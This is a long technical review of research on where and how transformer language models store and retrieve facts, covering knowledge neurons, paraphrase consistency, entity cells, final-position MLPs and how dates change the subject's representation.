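Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 29%, which would take an answer from 30% to about 21%. Doubling their activity raised it by 31%. Silencing or doubling neurons chosen by activity alone had almost no effect. A fall of 29% is large for about four neurons out of 36,864, but most of the answer's probability remained, so these neurons are not the only source of the fact. The fall is also partly built into the method, which picks neurons by estimating what silencing them would do.

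Text from the web provides a more independent test. The neurons for Ireland's capital had an average activity of 5.77 on a sentence calling Dublin "the capital and largest city of Ireland", with "Dublin" blanked out, and 1.27 on a sentence calling Dublin Ireland's most iconic destination. Both sentences contain the same subject and attribute, so the neurons seem to respond to the relation as well.

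Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by editing the neurons' value vectors. They subtracted the vector for the old answer and added eight times the vector for the new one. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and in none when they edited random neurons.

These results come from the blank, where BERT can already have combined the subject and the relation because it reads in both directions. Query-dependent retrieval predicts that neurons at that position will respond to the combination. Enrichment is a claim about the subject's own tokens, and Dai and colleagues did not score the neurons at "Ireland".

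### The same method finds neurons for grammar

Niu and colleagues applied the scoring and filtering to grammar, using BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". The model has to give the correct word a higher probability than the incorrect one.

A search for grammar neurons in BERT found the same layer 9 neuron for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun, and a different neuron, in layer 10, for most combinations with "this" or "that". Silencing the plural neuron made plural words such as "two", "both" and "several" less likely and most singular ones more likely, although the search had used only "this", "that", "these" and "those". The grammar neurons were in the same top layers as the neurons for facts. Niu and colleagues also compared the full pattern of scores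 across prompts, which requires no cutoff, and found that facts and grammar were localized to a similar degree.

Silencing these neurons seldom changed which word the model preferred. At most, the share of correct choices fell from 100% to 94.8%. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation on CounterFact. Editing knowledge neurons produced the requested answer in 47.86% of cases in T5-XL, which, like BERT, reads its input in both directions, and in 1.66% of cases in GPT-J.

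The plural neuron also did not follow the rules of grammar exactly. Silencing it made "scattered" less likely, a word that appears more often with plural nouns but is also grammatical with singular ones, as in "scattered rioting". Because of evidence like this, Niu and colleagues deny that such neurons hold knowledge. They draw a similar conclusion about ROME, whose edits often fail to carry over to reversed or synonymous statements.

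The grammar results show that high scores, even consistent ones, are not specific to facts, but they don't rule out neurons that store facts. The same MLP could contain neurons for grammar and neurons for capitals, and the method would find both. The argument from word patterns is also less decisive for facts than for grammar. A model learns that Dublin is Ireland's capital from text in which these words occur together, so we should expect sensitivity to co-occurrence however the model stores the fact. Niu and colleagues' stronger argument concerns reliability. If silencing or editing the neurons usually leaves the answer unchanged, much of what determines the answer must be elsewhere.

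### How often do paraphrases share neurons?

Chen and colleagues dropped Dai's paraphrase filter and measured how much the phrasings have in common. They found the top neurons for each phrasing separately and calculated a consistency score:

consistency = (neurons found for at least two phrasings) / (neurons found for any phrasing)

Suppose the first phrasing yields neurons 1, 2 and 3, the second yields 3, 4 and 5, and the third yields 6 and 7. Only neuron 3 appears more than once, so the score is 1/7, or 0.14. If a neuron had to appear for every phrasing, the score would be 0. Chen and colleagues chose the more lenient rule so that an occasional miss by the scoring method would not matter much.

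They called a fact inconsistent if its score was below 0.1, so the example above would count as consistent. They tested about 27,600 ParaRel facts with three scoring methods. The share of facts that were inconsistent under all three was 42% in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2-7B and 77% in LLaMA3-8B. Even the facts that passed in LLaMA3-8B had average scores of only 0.16 to 0.19.

The agreement between the three methods is weaker support than it seems, because all are versions of integrated gradients and could share the same flaws. The trend across models is also hard to interpret. LLaMA3-8B has more than ten times as many MLP neurons as GPT-2, so a noisy method would be less likely to pick the same neuron twice by chance. The newest and largest of the three models also had the most inconsistent facts, which fits poorly with Chen and colleagues' speculation that facts a model has mastered may be more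 consistent.

### What happens when researchers erase one phrasing's neurons?

Erasing neurons gives better evidence than comparing lists of them. Chen and colleagues set the weights of the neurons for one phrasing of a question to zero, then asked the question in that phrasing and in others. They also erased the neurons for all phrasings together. The table gives the results for LLaMA3-8B. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so an increase indicates general damage.

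| Facts | Neurons erased | Original phrasing now fails | Other phrasings now fail | Unrelated answers unchanged | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | One phrasing's | 28% | 30% | 83% | 4% |
| Inconsistent | One phrasing's | 34% | 4% | 90% | 5% |
| Inconsistent | All phrasings' | 36% | 40% | 50% | 105% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons for one phrasing removed the answer to that phrasing in 34% of cases, but to other phrasings in only 4%. For consistent facts, it affected the other phrasings almost as much. Erasing the neurons for every phrasing removed the answers to the other phrasings too, but it also changed half of the unrelated answers and roughly doubled perplexity.

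Chen and colleagues conclude that, for facts with inconsistent knowledge neurons, the neurons correspond to the query rather than the fact. They call this view query localization and treat facts with consistent neurons as a special case.

### Does attention choose the neurons?

The second part of query localization is that attention selects the neurons for the current phrasing. To test this, Chen and colleagues added up the attention that each token position receives in each head. They called the positions whose total exceeded a scaling factor times the average total "knowledge synapses", then weakened or strengthened the attention to them.

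Weakening attention substantially reduced the activity of the knowledge neurons for the current phrasing and lowered the probability of the answer. The activity of neurons for other phrasings changed little, as did that of randomly chosen neurons. Strengthening attention affected the answer much less, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the right neurons already being selected.

The comparison with other neurons is evidence against general disruption, but the intervention was broad. With the scaling factor of 0.3 that Chen and colleagues give, the positions left out together receive less than 30% of all attention, so the experiment altered most of what attention moves. Any account would predict that neurons important to an answer become less active when they lose information about the subject and relation. The experiment shows that their activity depends on attention. To show that attention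 selects among several stores of one fact, researchers would have to redirect it so that one phrasing activates another phrasing's neurons and the model still gives the right answer.

### Can the neurons carry a fact into another prompt?

If the highest-scoring neurons supply a fact, copying their activity into a different prompt should transfer that fact. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) tests this in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. For five pairs of countries and their capitals, Balogh copied the activity of the top 20 neurons from one country's prompt into another's. The capital did not transfer in any of the five pairs, and the probability of the inserted country's capital changed by less than 0.02 percentage points. Balogh describes the experiment as illustrative because five pairs are too few to be evidence on their own.

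Balogh's larger tests suggest why the transplant failed. Across 20 factual prompts, many of the same neurons scored highly whatever the fact, and eight each ranked in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts. On average, 7.3 of a prompt's top 20 neurons came from a group of 27 that Balogh had already identified from ordinary text, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Balogh argues that these 27 neurons adjust predictions in general ways. Five of them, which Balogh calls the core, tend to be active together and push the model toward common words such as "the" and "in".

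Niu and colleagues' work on grammar supports this interpretation. They had also searched GPT-2 for neurons involved in masculine agreement, such as choosing "himself" over "herself", and listed five. Three of these are among Balogh's core neurons, so the scoring method picked out some of the same neurons for facts about the world and for the gender of a pronoun.

Silencing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8 percentage points across the 20 prompts, with increases in 17 of them. This is the opposite of what Dai and colleagues found in BERT. It is also odd because, by the score's definition, silencing a neuron with a positive score should lower the probability. Either the 20 neurons interact strongly when silenced together, or the ranking included neurons with large negative scores. In both cases, the result is better evidence of how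 these neurons shape the output than of where the fact is.

The transplant does not count against either account of recall, because it covered only the last layer. Balogh also summed the outputs of that layer's neurons outside the group of 27 to see whether they favored the right answer. For 15 prompts about capitals, the right answer never reached the top ten. If the last layer does not supply capitals, the transplant could not have carried one over, and MLPs in earlier layers could still supply them, at the subject or at the final position. Balogh also leaves open whether the neurons in BERT, few of which were shared between relations, really store facts.

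### Different stores, or different routes to one?

The neurons identified for a fact can vary with phrasing even if the model doesn't store the fact separately for each phrasing. The cutoffs can exaggerate small differences. If the threshold is 20% of the top score, a neuron that scores 21% for one phrasing and 19% for another appears on only one list, although its role has barely changed. Phrasing can also affect which words the model predicts next, apart from the fact itself. A model may give "the" a higher probability after "is a member of" than after "belongs to", and the neurons behind this difference can affect the probability of the answer without containing the fact.

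A further result from Chen and colleagues supports this explanation, although they present it as an application of query localization. They looked for neurons that scored highly and consistently across all phrasings of a fact, ranking each by 0.7 times its average score minus 0.3 times the standard deviation. In LLaMA3-8B, erasing the top-ranked neurons made other phrasings of inconsistent facts fail in 30% of cases, up from 4%. Perplexity rose by only 9%, and 88% of unrelated answers stayed the same. Even facts classed as inconsistent therefore seem to have neurons that matter across phrasings. However, the researchers selected the neurons using the same phrasings on which they measured success. A better test would select neurons using some phrasings and measure the effect of erasing them on new ones.

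Redundancy could also make a single phrasing's neurons look more specific than they are. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same team, describes pairs of neurons in which silencing either one barely changes the answer's probability but silencing both removes much of it. The team found such pairs in multilingual models and in the English-language BERT and GPT-2. If a fact has several partial copies, different phrasings may rely on different copies, and erasing one copy will leave the others working. However, the experiment compared neurons within one phrasing, so it shows that backups exist but not that they explain the differences between phrasings.

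The same paper tested translation, a more extreme kind of paraphrase. In two multilingual models, the researchers suppressed or strengthened the neurons that a fact shared between English and Chinese. On Chinese prompts, this changed the probability of the fact's answer 3.6 to 4.4 times as much, on average, as the probability of an unrelated fact's answer. On English prompts, the ratio was only 1.2 to 1.3. When they changed the neurons found in one language and tested the fact in the other, the ratio was 1.1 to 1.2. The Chinese results suggest that some neurons are not tied to the words of the question, but the English results add little support. The unrelated fact always had a different type of relation, so a neuron that helps with every question about capitals would pass the test as easily as one that stores the capital of Tanzania.

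Experiments on whole layers suggest redundancy in how models process the subject. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, used prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They passed Merkel's hidden states through only a few layers and filled the skipped layers with states from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name. In LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts needed more than one layer, and the layers were often not adjacent. For most facts, a second, deeper set of layers also worked.

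The prompt stayed the same, so the model can take a different route without being asked a different question. If Hochman and colleagues had identified neurons along each route, they might have found two different sets of neurons for the same fact, phrased the same way. However, the second route appears only when researchers force the model off its usual one. Nor is the second route evidence that the fact is stored in one place, since the layers on each route could hold part or all of it.

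The strongest reply in favor of query dependence is that noise alone cannot explain the erasure results. If the scoring method had picked neurons at random, erasing them would have failed on the original phrasing too. Instead, erasing them removed the answer in 34% of cases with the original phrasing and 4% with other phrasings, so the neurons matter more for one phrasing than for another. But these results don't establish whether the neurons hold the fact or help turn it into the next word of a particular sentence. Processing would depend on the query either way, but retrieval would do so only if the neurons hold the fact.

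### Neurons that respond to the subject

Whether neurons appear to belong to facts or to something else depends partly on which prompts researchers compare. Dai's method selects neurons that stay important across phrasings of one fact. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that stay active at the last subject token across different questions about one subject, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump".

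They compared each neuron's activity with its average on 399 general prompts, measured in standard deviations, and called the result z. They then ranked neurons by

stability = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

A neuron ranks highly if it responds strongly, and by a similar amount, to every prompt about the subject. The relation comes before the name in these prompts, so the words "origin" and "role" could have changed which neurons respond to "Trump". The causal mask does not rule this out.

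For 200 well-known subjects, nearly all the top neurons in Qwen2.5-7B were in the first six of its 28 layers. The researchers called them entity cells. For Barack Obama, the same neuron ranked first for most misspellings and variants of his name. Multiplying its activity by −3 reduced the model's recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123 on a normalized scale, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a similarly selective effect.

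Yona and colleagues then replaced the subject's name with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?". They set the state at "X" to an average over many subjects and activated one subject's neuron. The correct answer was among the model's top five predictions for 63.3% of 109 questions that it could answer when given the name. The figure was 1.8% with the average state alone or with another subject's neuron. They tuned the strength of activation for each subject, so 63.3% may be an overestimate. The effects were weaker in the other six models they tested.

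This is the best neuron-level evidence that something stays fixed when the question changes. In the Google DeepMind experiment on Michael Jordan in Pythia 2.8B, by contrast, a neuron's effect on one fact barely predicted its effect on another. The results may differ because of the models or the interventions, since reversing and tripling a neuron's activity is much more drastic than replacing it with an average.

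An entity cell may give access to facts without containing any of them. Activating Obama's neuron at "X" could load his spouse and birthplace into the state there, as the enrichment hypothesis predicts. It could also just mark "X" as Obama, leaving later layers to look up the spouse after combining his identity with the question. Yona and colleagues describe the neurons as access points to an identity. The model can therefore use the same neurons at the subject for every question, while the neurons that produce the answer change with the relation and the phrasing.

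## Do MLPs at the final position work out the answer?

If a neuron at "Obama" only marks who the question is about, some later component must supply the answer. In the strong form of query-dependent retrieval, MLPs at the final position do this. The main evidence comes from questions about capital cities. Late MLPs clearly matter for these questions, but much of what they add seems to be the same for every country.

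### From "France" to "Paris" in GPT-2 small

Lv and colleagues ran most of their experiments on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. They combined 15 countries with 15 templates, such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", to make 225 prompts. After each layer, they projected the state at the final position onto the vocabulary. The country became prominent at layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10.

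To find out which attention heads contributed, the researchers replaced each head's output at the final position with its average over all the prompts, which removes information about which country the prompt names. Two heads, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10, had by far the largest direct effect on the capital's score. Both attend mainly to the country, and the more they attend to it, the more their outputs promote the country's name.

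The head in layer 9 also maps countries to capitals. Its weights produce some correct capitals even when applied to a country's starting vector, before any layer has processed it, so this part of the lookup does not need an MLP at either position.

Within layer 10, the country was still ahead after attention, and the capital was ahead after the MLP. But when the researchers projected the MLP's output on its own, both words had a probability of zero. To see how such an output could change the winner, they approximated it as

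m ≈ b + Σₕ wₕaₕ + wᵣx

Here aₕ is the output of head h in the same layer, x is the state before the layer, and each w is a single number. The vector b and the w's are the same for every prompt. The researchers compared b with the direction from the country's output vector to the capital's, within the plane that contains both vectors. The similarity was 0.946, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.361 for the MLP's whole output. They conclude that the MLP applies a function like get_capital by adding a component that turns the state away from "France" and toward "Paris".

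However, b is the same for France and Japan, so it cannot determine which capital the model names. The rest of the formula is a rescaled copy of what the heads and earlier layers already supplied. The approximation also seems fairly good. When the researchers replaced the real MLP outputs with it, the correct capital's average score hardly changed (13.08 in one version and 13.15 in the other).

A general push toward capitals can look like a lookup, as some invented scores show. Suppose that, after attention, France scores 6, Paris 5, Japan 2 and Tokyo 1. The MLP then subtracts 1 from every country and adds 3 to every capital. Paris now leads with 8, followed by France with 5 and Tokyo with 4. The top word has changed from "France" to "Paris", but Paris was already ahead of Tokyo before the MLP. In a prompt about Japan, the same push would produce "Tokyo".

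The figure of 0.946 is also not very striking, because a random direction in a plane would score at least that high about one time in ten. A general shift from countries toward cities would also score well for all 15 countries.

### Moving an MLP's output to another prompt

The MLP output that Merullo and colleagues transferred from "Poland" to "China" came from layer 19 of GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model. To test it on many countries, they wrote nonsense prompts that lead the model to predict "China" without hinting that a capital is wanted, such as "table mug free China" repeated several times. They replaced the outputs of the last six MLPs on these prompts with the layer 19 output from the Poland prompt.

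On average, the correct capital rose from about 10th place to 3rd. It reached first place for 21.3% of countries, while for about 37% the intervention had no real effect. In a further test on US states, the correct capital rose from about 17th to 4th. The effect on capitals was much weaker in GPT-J, though the researchers point out that the right layers to replace may differ between models.

The last six MLPs could not have retrieved Beijing, because the researchers replaced their outputs with an output computed for Poland. Where the experiment worked, the link between China and Beijing must have come from earlier layers or from attention heads, which still had access to "China" in the prompt.

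The late MLPs may still be necessary. Merullo and colleagues removed MLPs from the top of each model downward and compared questions whose answers appear in the prompt with questions whose answers the model must supply. In one task, the model had to give an object's color, either by copying the word from the prompt or by capitalizing it. When they removed 24 MLPs from the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM, accuracy fell to 1% if the word needed a capital letter, but by only 17% if it did not. Questions about capital cities showed the same contrast. This fits a general push, because without it "France" would stay ahead of "Paris". But they removed the MLPs at every position, so the experiment does not isolate the MLPs' role at the final one.

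### Raising every answer of the right type

Chughtai and colleagues' results for final-position MLPs in Pythia 2.8B also fit a general push. For the prompt "England has the capital city of", they added up the direct contributions of all these MLPs to each word's score. The words that gained most were "Budapest", "Oslo" and "Birmingham", and "London" was not in the top 50. When the prompt asked for the country of the Eiffel Tower, the MLPs raised the scores of Niger, Burkina Faso and Georgia, and France was also outside the top 50.

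The researchers also swapped the outputs of all the final-position MLPs between prompts about different athletes. On average, this made little difference to how well the model named the sport. If those MLPs had worked out each athlete's sport, the swap should have changed the answer. But for some other relations, the MLPs did have a substantial indirect effect, which means they changed what later components contributed. Chughtai and colleagues don't explain these cases.

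Adding up the contributions of all the MLPs could also hide one that favors the correct answer. Lv and colleagues found that the last layer of several models lowers the correct answer's probability. In GPT-2 small, the last MLP shifts the state toward an average of common words. When they subtracted the constant part of its output, the correct capital's probability rose from 15.5% to 25.9%. If Pythia's last MLP has a similar effect, it could cancel an earlier MLP's contribution to "London". Separate totals for each layer would show whether this happens.

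### What does noise on the relation reveal?

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Relation Also Knows*, argue that earlier work paid too little attention to what the model retrieves from the relation. They reversed Meng and colleagues' causal tracing by adding noise to the relation's tokens instead of the subject's. They then restored one clean MLP or attention output at a time and measured how far the answer's probability recovered:

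effect = P(answer, with one output restored) − P(answer, with noise)

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, restoring an output at the last relation token recovered 2.23 percentage points on average, compared with 0.03 to 0.06 at other positions. GPT-J showed a similar contrast. In Llama-2 7B, the effect was only 0.06 points at the last relation token and 0.01 to 0.02 elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues note that the last relation token in these prompts is also the final position. Everything the model uses for its prediction must reach that position, so we should expect a large effect there under either account. The restored output might contain the relation, a list of possible answers or the answer itself. The low figures at the subject don't help decide between the accounts either. When the subject comes first, the causal mask prevents noise on later words from changing its states, so restoring them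 has no effect.

Ending the prompt with a token that isn't part of the relation better separates the effect of the last word from that of its position. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) did this for facts learned through finetuning, or additional training. Retrieval still happened at the last token, so its position seems to matter more than its meaning. One of the retrieval routes the study found relied on MLPs in the final layers, with weights that came from training on the tested relations. This is some of the better evidence for retrieval at the final position, but it concerns newly added facts.

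Liu and colleagues also looked at which words the state at the final position promotes. They collected 200 possible answers for each relation, such as languages for "is a native speaker of", and measured what share of the state's top 50 tokens was among them. In GPT-2 XL, this share rose until about layer 36 of 48 and then leveled off. In one prompt about a person's native language, the top tokens at layer 35 included "English", "Arabic", "Spanish" and "Hindi". Removing the MLPs' outputs at the final position reduced the share much more than removing attention's outputs.

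This supports the idea that late MLPs assemble answers of the right type. Liu and colleagues go further and argue that the model extracts the correct answer from this collection. They point out that 68% of the correct answers in GPT-2 XL were among the 200 collected for the relation, and that the correct answer's rank improved along with the share, with a correlation of 0.97 across layers. But two quantities that both improve with depth will be strongly correlated even if neither causes the other. The 68% figure is also weak evidence of extraction, because a list of common languages will include most people's native language, whoever the prompt is about.

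Their measurements of the MLP's keys are a problem for the strong form of query-dependent retrieval. An MLP that works out a subject's attribute needs a key that differs between subjects. But at the final position, the keys for prompts with the same relation and different subjects had an average similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.39 for paraphrases. Liu and colleagues read the higher figure as a sign that the keys contain little information about the subject, although at 0.54 they could still contain some.

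*Beyond Importance* (2026) found a similar division in GPT-2 small by swapping components' outputs between prompts. Swapping the output of attention in layer 9 had about a fifth of its usual effect when the two prompts shared a subject, but about its usual effect when they shared a relation. Layer 9 contains one of Lv and colleagues' two main heads. The first MLP at the final position was sensitive to the relation. The late MLPs, where a lookup from subject to answer should occur, showed no comparable sensitivity to the prompt's content.

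### Neurons that serve a whole relation

In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that respond to a relation whatever the subject. They studied 12 relations in Llama-2 7B and 13B, using prompts such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:". They averaged each MLP neuron's activity over the prompt and scored how well this average alone separated one relation's prompts from those of other relations. They then set the 3,000 highest-scoring neurons to zero and tested the model on 50 facts with the same relation, whose subjects had not appeared in the facts used to select the neurons.

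Accuracy fell noticeably for most relations, whereas zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The number of neurons needed to lower accuracy varied widely by relation. For the constellation a star belongs to, zeroing 50 neurons in the 7B model reduced accuracy from 80% to 50%. For people's occupations, accuracy remained at about 20% even with 50,000 neurons zeroed.

These results are evidence that the model stores knowledge about relations. A neuron that contained only the name of NVIDIA's chief executive could not affect questions about other companies. The damage must come from disrupting something the model does for all these questions, such as recognizing that they ask for a chief executive, directing attention to the relevant part of the subject's state, or promoting people's names. The neurons could do any of these without storing who runs which company. That information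 could be in the subject's state, in an attention head or in other neurons at the final position.

All the prompts for a relation also have the same wording, so some of the neurons might only detect a word such as "CEO". To test this, Liu and colleagues translated the new questions into five other languages. Accuracy still fell in nearly all of these languages, so the neurons are not tied to particular English words.

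The damage was uneven within each relation. Facts the model still recalled generally appeared more often in a large collection of web text than facts it lost, although the difference was statistically significant only in the 13B model. The damage also built up across many neurons. In the 7B model, 103 answers were correct with 1,000 neurons zeroed but wrong with 3,000. Zeroing only the additional 2,000 made just 25 of these answers wrong. If each fact depended on a few neurons of its own, zeroing those 2,000 should have made most of the 103 wrong.

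The experiment does not show that these neurons act at the final position, because the researchers averaged activity over all the tokens and zeroed the neurons at every position. Since "CEO" comes before "NVIDIA" in the prompt, the neurons could affect what the model computes at the subject.

### When do models take this route?

The subject appears at the final position before the answer does most clearly for capital cities, and this pattern does not depend on putting the relation first. Lv and colleagues repeated their experiment with prompts such as "France's capital is", where the state at "France" cannot reflect the question because the question comes later. The same two heads remained important, and the similarity between b and the direction from country to capital was 0.944. But the country's probability at layer 9 fell from as much as 50% to 5%, and "located" became the most likely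 word. When they put examples of other capitals before the question, the difference between the two word orders disappeared. So the wording affects how visible the pattern is, even when the same components are involved.

The pattern also appears in larger GPT-2 models and in Llama-2 7B, but not everywhere. In OPT-1.3B, the researchers examined an MLP they expected to turn "England" into "London". The constant part of its output mostly favored the noncommittal word "not" over "England" (a similarity of 0.778) and hardly favored "London" over "England" (0.1).

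The sequence is less clear for the developers of products. In GPT-2 small, the developer's name emerged at layer 8, where the similarity was 0.635. The main head that Lv and colleagues identified as moving the product's name is in layer 10, so it could not have supplied that name to the MLP in layer 8. Other heads may have moved the product's name earlier, or attention may have brought the developer's name directly.

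Other relations do not show the pattern. In Merullo and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 Medium correctly named 73% of people's nationalities and 71% of countries' official languages, but the subject never became prominent at the final position. Attention may deliver these attributes directly, or the subject's identity may be present in a form that vocabulary projection misses.

Merullo and colleagues speculate that heads copy the subject itself when the model has not been able to enrich it. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) offers a way to examine this, because it compares language models with vision-language models built on top of them, which receive the subject as a picture. The language models used both early layers at the subject's tokens and later layers at the final position. Three vision-language models from the LLaVA family used only the later layers, while Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both.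 Whether a model retrieves facts late may depend on whether the subject arrives in a form that its early MLPs can use.

### How could an experiment separate copying from computing?

A direct test would swap MLP outputs between two ordinary prompts with the same relation. While the model processes "The capital of France is", researchers could replace the MLP outputs at the final position with those from "The capital of Japan is". They would keep the attention heads' outputs there fixed at their values from the France prompt, so that the swap could not change what attention delivers. Both sets of MLP outputs contain the same general push toward capitals. If attention has already brought "Paris" to the final position, the answer should stay the same. If the MLPs look up the capital, the answer should change to "Tokyo".

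Chughtai and colleagues' swap between athletes is close to this test, and its result supports copying. But sports are a poor case for finding computation, because simple addition usually gives the right answer. Birthplaces and citizenships, as in the example of Nina and Paul, would make a better test.

If the model still gives the same answer after the exchange, the attribute could have come from either the subject's state or the head that read it. To tell which, researchers could remove what the middle MLPs add at "France" and use a probe to check that the state still identifies the country. If the head's output still favors "Paris" over "Tokyo" before any later MLP acts, the head's own weights link France to Paris. If that preference disappears but the complete model still answers "Paris", the later MLPs can compute the capital from the country's identity. If the complete model no longer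 answers "Paris", the result would be harder to interpret, because the altered state might encode France in a form that the probe can read but the model's own heads can't.

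## Does text before the subject change what is written into it?

In "The capital of France is", the relation comes first, so the state at "France" could depend on it. For prompts in this order, only experiments can show whether it does. The best evidence that earlier text can change what the model writes at the subject comes from dates.

### How a year changes the state at "Ronaldo"

The correct completion of "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" depends on the year. It is Real Madrid after "In 2010" and Juventus after "In 2020". Niwa and colleagues divide the prompt "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" into four spans: the year ("2010"), the subject ("Cristiano Ronaldo"), the relation ("played") and the final position ("for").

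They used facts from TempLAMA, a dataset of Wikidata facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, and kept only those for which the model gave correct and different answers for at least two years. Five completed examples preceded each question, none of which shared its year, subject or relation, so nothing before "Ronaldo" showed that the question would be about a team. The four models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral 8B and a Llama 8B model that DeepSeek had trained further.

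Most of the experiments compare two prompts that differ only in the year, so any difference between the two runs must come from the year. The two prompts have different correct answers, and the model gets both right.

Niwa and colleagues first blocked attention to the year, nine layers at a time. Blocking it from the subject lowered the right answer's probability mainly when done in the early and middle layers. Blocking it from the final position lowered the probability from the middle layers onward, while blocking it from the relation had little effect. So the model uses the year when processing the subject's name, in roughly the layers where enrichment is supposed to happen.

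They then ran the 2020 prompt and replaced the state at the last subject token with the one from the 2010 prompt. In all four models, the 2010 answer's score rose and the 2020 answer's score fell. The scores of answers from other years, where there were any, hardly changed. If the new state had merely made clubs in general more likely, all these scores should have risen.

Perhaps "2010" adds the same vector to every name. To test this, the researchers averaged the difference between the 2010 and 2020 states over other subjects and added this average to Ronaldo's 2020 state. They did the same for other pairs of years. They also stopped the rest of the question from reading the year, so that the model could get it only from Ronaldo's state. The table shows the fraction of the difference between the two original runs that each intervention recovered.

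| Model | State from the other year's prompt | Average year difference added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Qwen | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Ministral | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | −0.01 |

The shared difference accounts for at most about a quarter of the effect. The figures come from the layer where the two interventions differ most, which makes the contrast look as large as possible. However, the difference was statistically significant in every model.

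Most of the change is therefore specific to the subject. This does not prove that the state at "Ronaldo" contains "Real Madrid". The state might instead encode "Ronaldo in 2010" in a way that is not a simple sum of player and year, and a later component might look up the club. Niwa and colleagues measured the scores at the end of the model, which would change in either case.

The relation affected how later layers read the state. The researchers identified the 10% of attention heads whose attention to the subject changed most when they changed the relation. Removing what these heads read from the subject changed 52% to 67% of correct predictions, compared with 8% to 12% for random heads that contributed similar amounts. This pattern fits enrichment well because the year influences what the model writes at the subject, while the relation influences what it reads from there.

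### The route that bypasses the subject

The final position also gets information directly from the year. To isolate this route, Niwa and colleagues calculated what attention brought to "for" from "2010" and from "2020". They then added the difference to the run with the other year. This recovered 37% to 49% of the gap between the two runs. When they held the outputs of the final position's MLPs fixed, the recovery fell to 1% or less.

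This is stronger evidence for work by final-position MLPs than the experiments on capital cities. A general push toward cities can turn "France" into "Paris", but choosing between Real Madrid and Juventus takes more than a general push toward football clubs. The MLPs might still make this choice indirectly, by using the year to steer later attention heads toward the right information at "Ronaldo", and holding the MLPs fixed would block that too. However, the outputs of MLPs in the upper layers directly favored the right answer. That measurement includes information that arrived through the subject, so it cannot show how much of the preference the MLPs computed from the year alone.

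The researchers allowed only the subject, only the final position, both, or neither to read the year, and measured how much each option increased the right answer's lead over a rival answer. In three models, the sum of the two separate gains was within 5% of the gain from both routes together. In the DeepSeek model, the sum was 7% lower. The two routes together accounted for 69% to 90% of the year's full effect, and the rest depended on other positions reading the year. Removing the year's influence from the subject did not strengthen the direct route from the year to the final position, so this experiment showed no sign of the compensation that complicates other knockout experiments.

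The subject route's share of the combined gain depends on the relation. It was 64% to 75% for the political or other position a person held, but only 20% to 46% for sports teams, so the final position usually contributes more in questions like the one about Ronaldo. For "owned by", the relation in the Beats Music example, the share was 14% to 34%, though this range comes from fewer facts and only three models.

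If the year comes after the name, the causal mask prevents it from affecting the subject's representation. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) moved the year from the end of a question to the start and found that every model improved, by a relative 1% to 5%. We would expect this if letting the year affect the subject's representation helps, but the gain is small and the year's position could matter for other reasons. Niwa and colleagues did not compare the two orders because, in English, putting the year between the subject and the answer requires a different construction or an unusual sentence.

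### Why might a relation behave differently from a date?

A date changes which facts about the subject are true, while a relation changes only which fact the model needs next. If the year is 2010, it is better for the model to write "Real Madrid" at "Ronaldo" than "Juventus", whatever the prompt goes on to ask. But France has the same capital and official language whichever one the prompt asks about.

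The model may also need the other facts later. In "The capital of France is Paris, and its official language is", for example, it can use the same state at "France" again when it processes the later words. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) make a similar point in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, arguing that training rewards a state that suits any question that might follow. Enrichment could therefore depend on dates but very little on relations.

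Gurnee and Tegmark tested this with probes that predicted a place's coordinates, or a date associated with a person, work or headline, from the last token of its name. In Llama-2 models, putting a question such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" before the name made little or no difference to the probes' accuracy. For places around the world, accuracy had little room to improve, since the probe for the largest model already explained about 91% of the variation in location. But for places in New York City it explained only about 36%, and asking for the location still did not help.

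This is the most direct evidence that the model loads an attribute to much the same extent whether or not the prompt has asked for it. However, a probe's accuracy only measures how well it can recover a location, and a question could make the location more influential without making it easier to recover. Earlier text also affected the state, since adding ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy by an amount that surprised the researchers.

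### Reading the answer at the end of a description

Two-step questions give a different result. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To answer by reasoning, a model must first work out that the singer is Stevie Wonder. They compared this prompt with one that replaced "the singer of" with "a plagiarist of". For each prompt, they projected the state at the end of the description onto the vocabulary, then checked whether the first token of "Stevie Wonder" was more likely with "the singer of".

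At the best layer, it did so in 63% of cases in Llama-2 7B, 64% in the 13B model and 76% in the 70B model, compared with 50% by chance. In the 70B model, the figure exceeded 80% for 38 of the 52 question types. Only the relation before the subject differs between the two prompts, so the relation does change what one can read at the subject.

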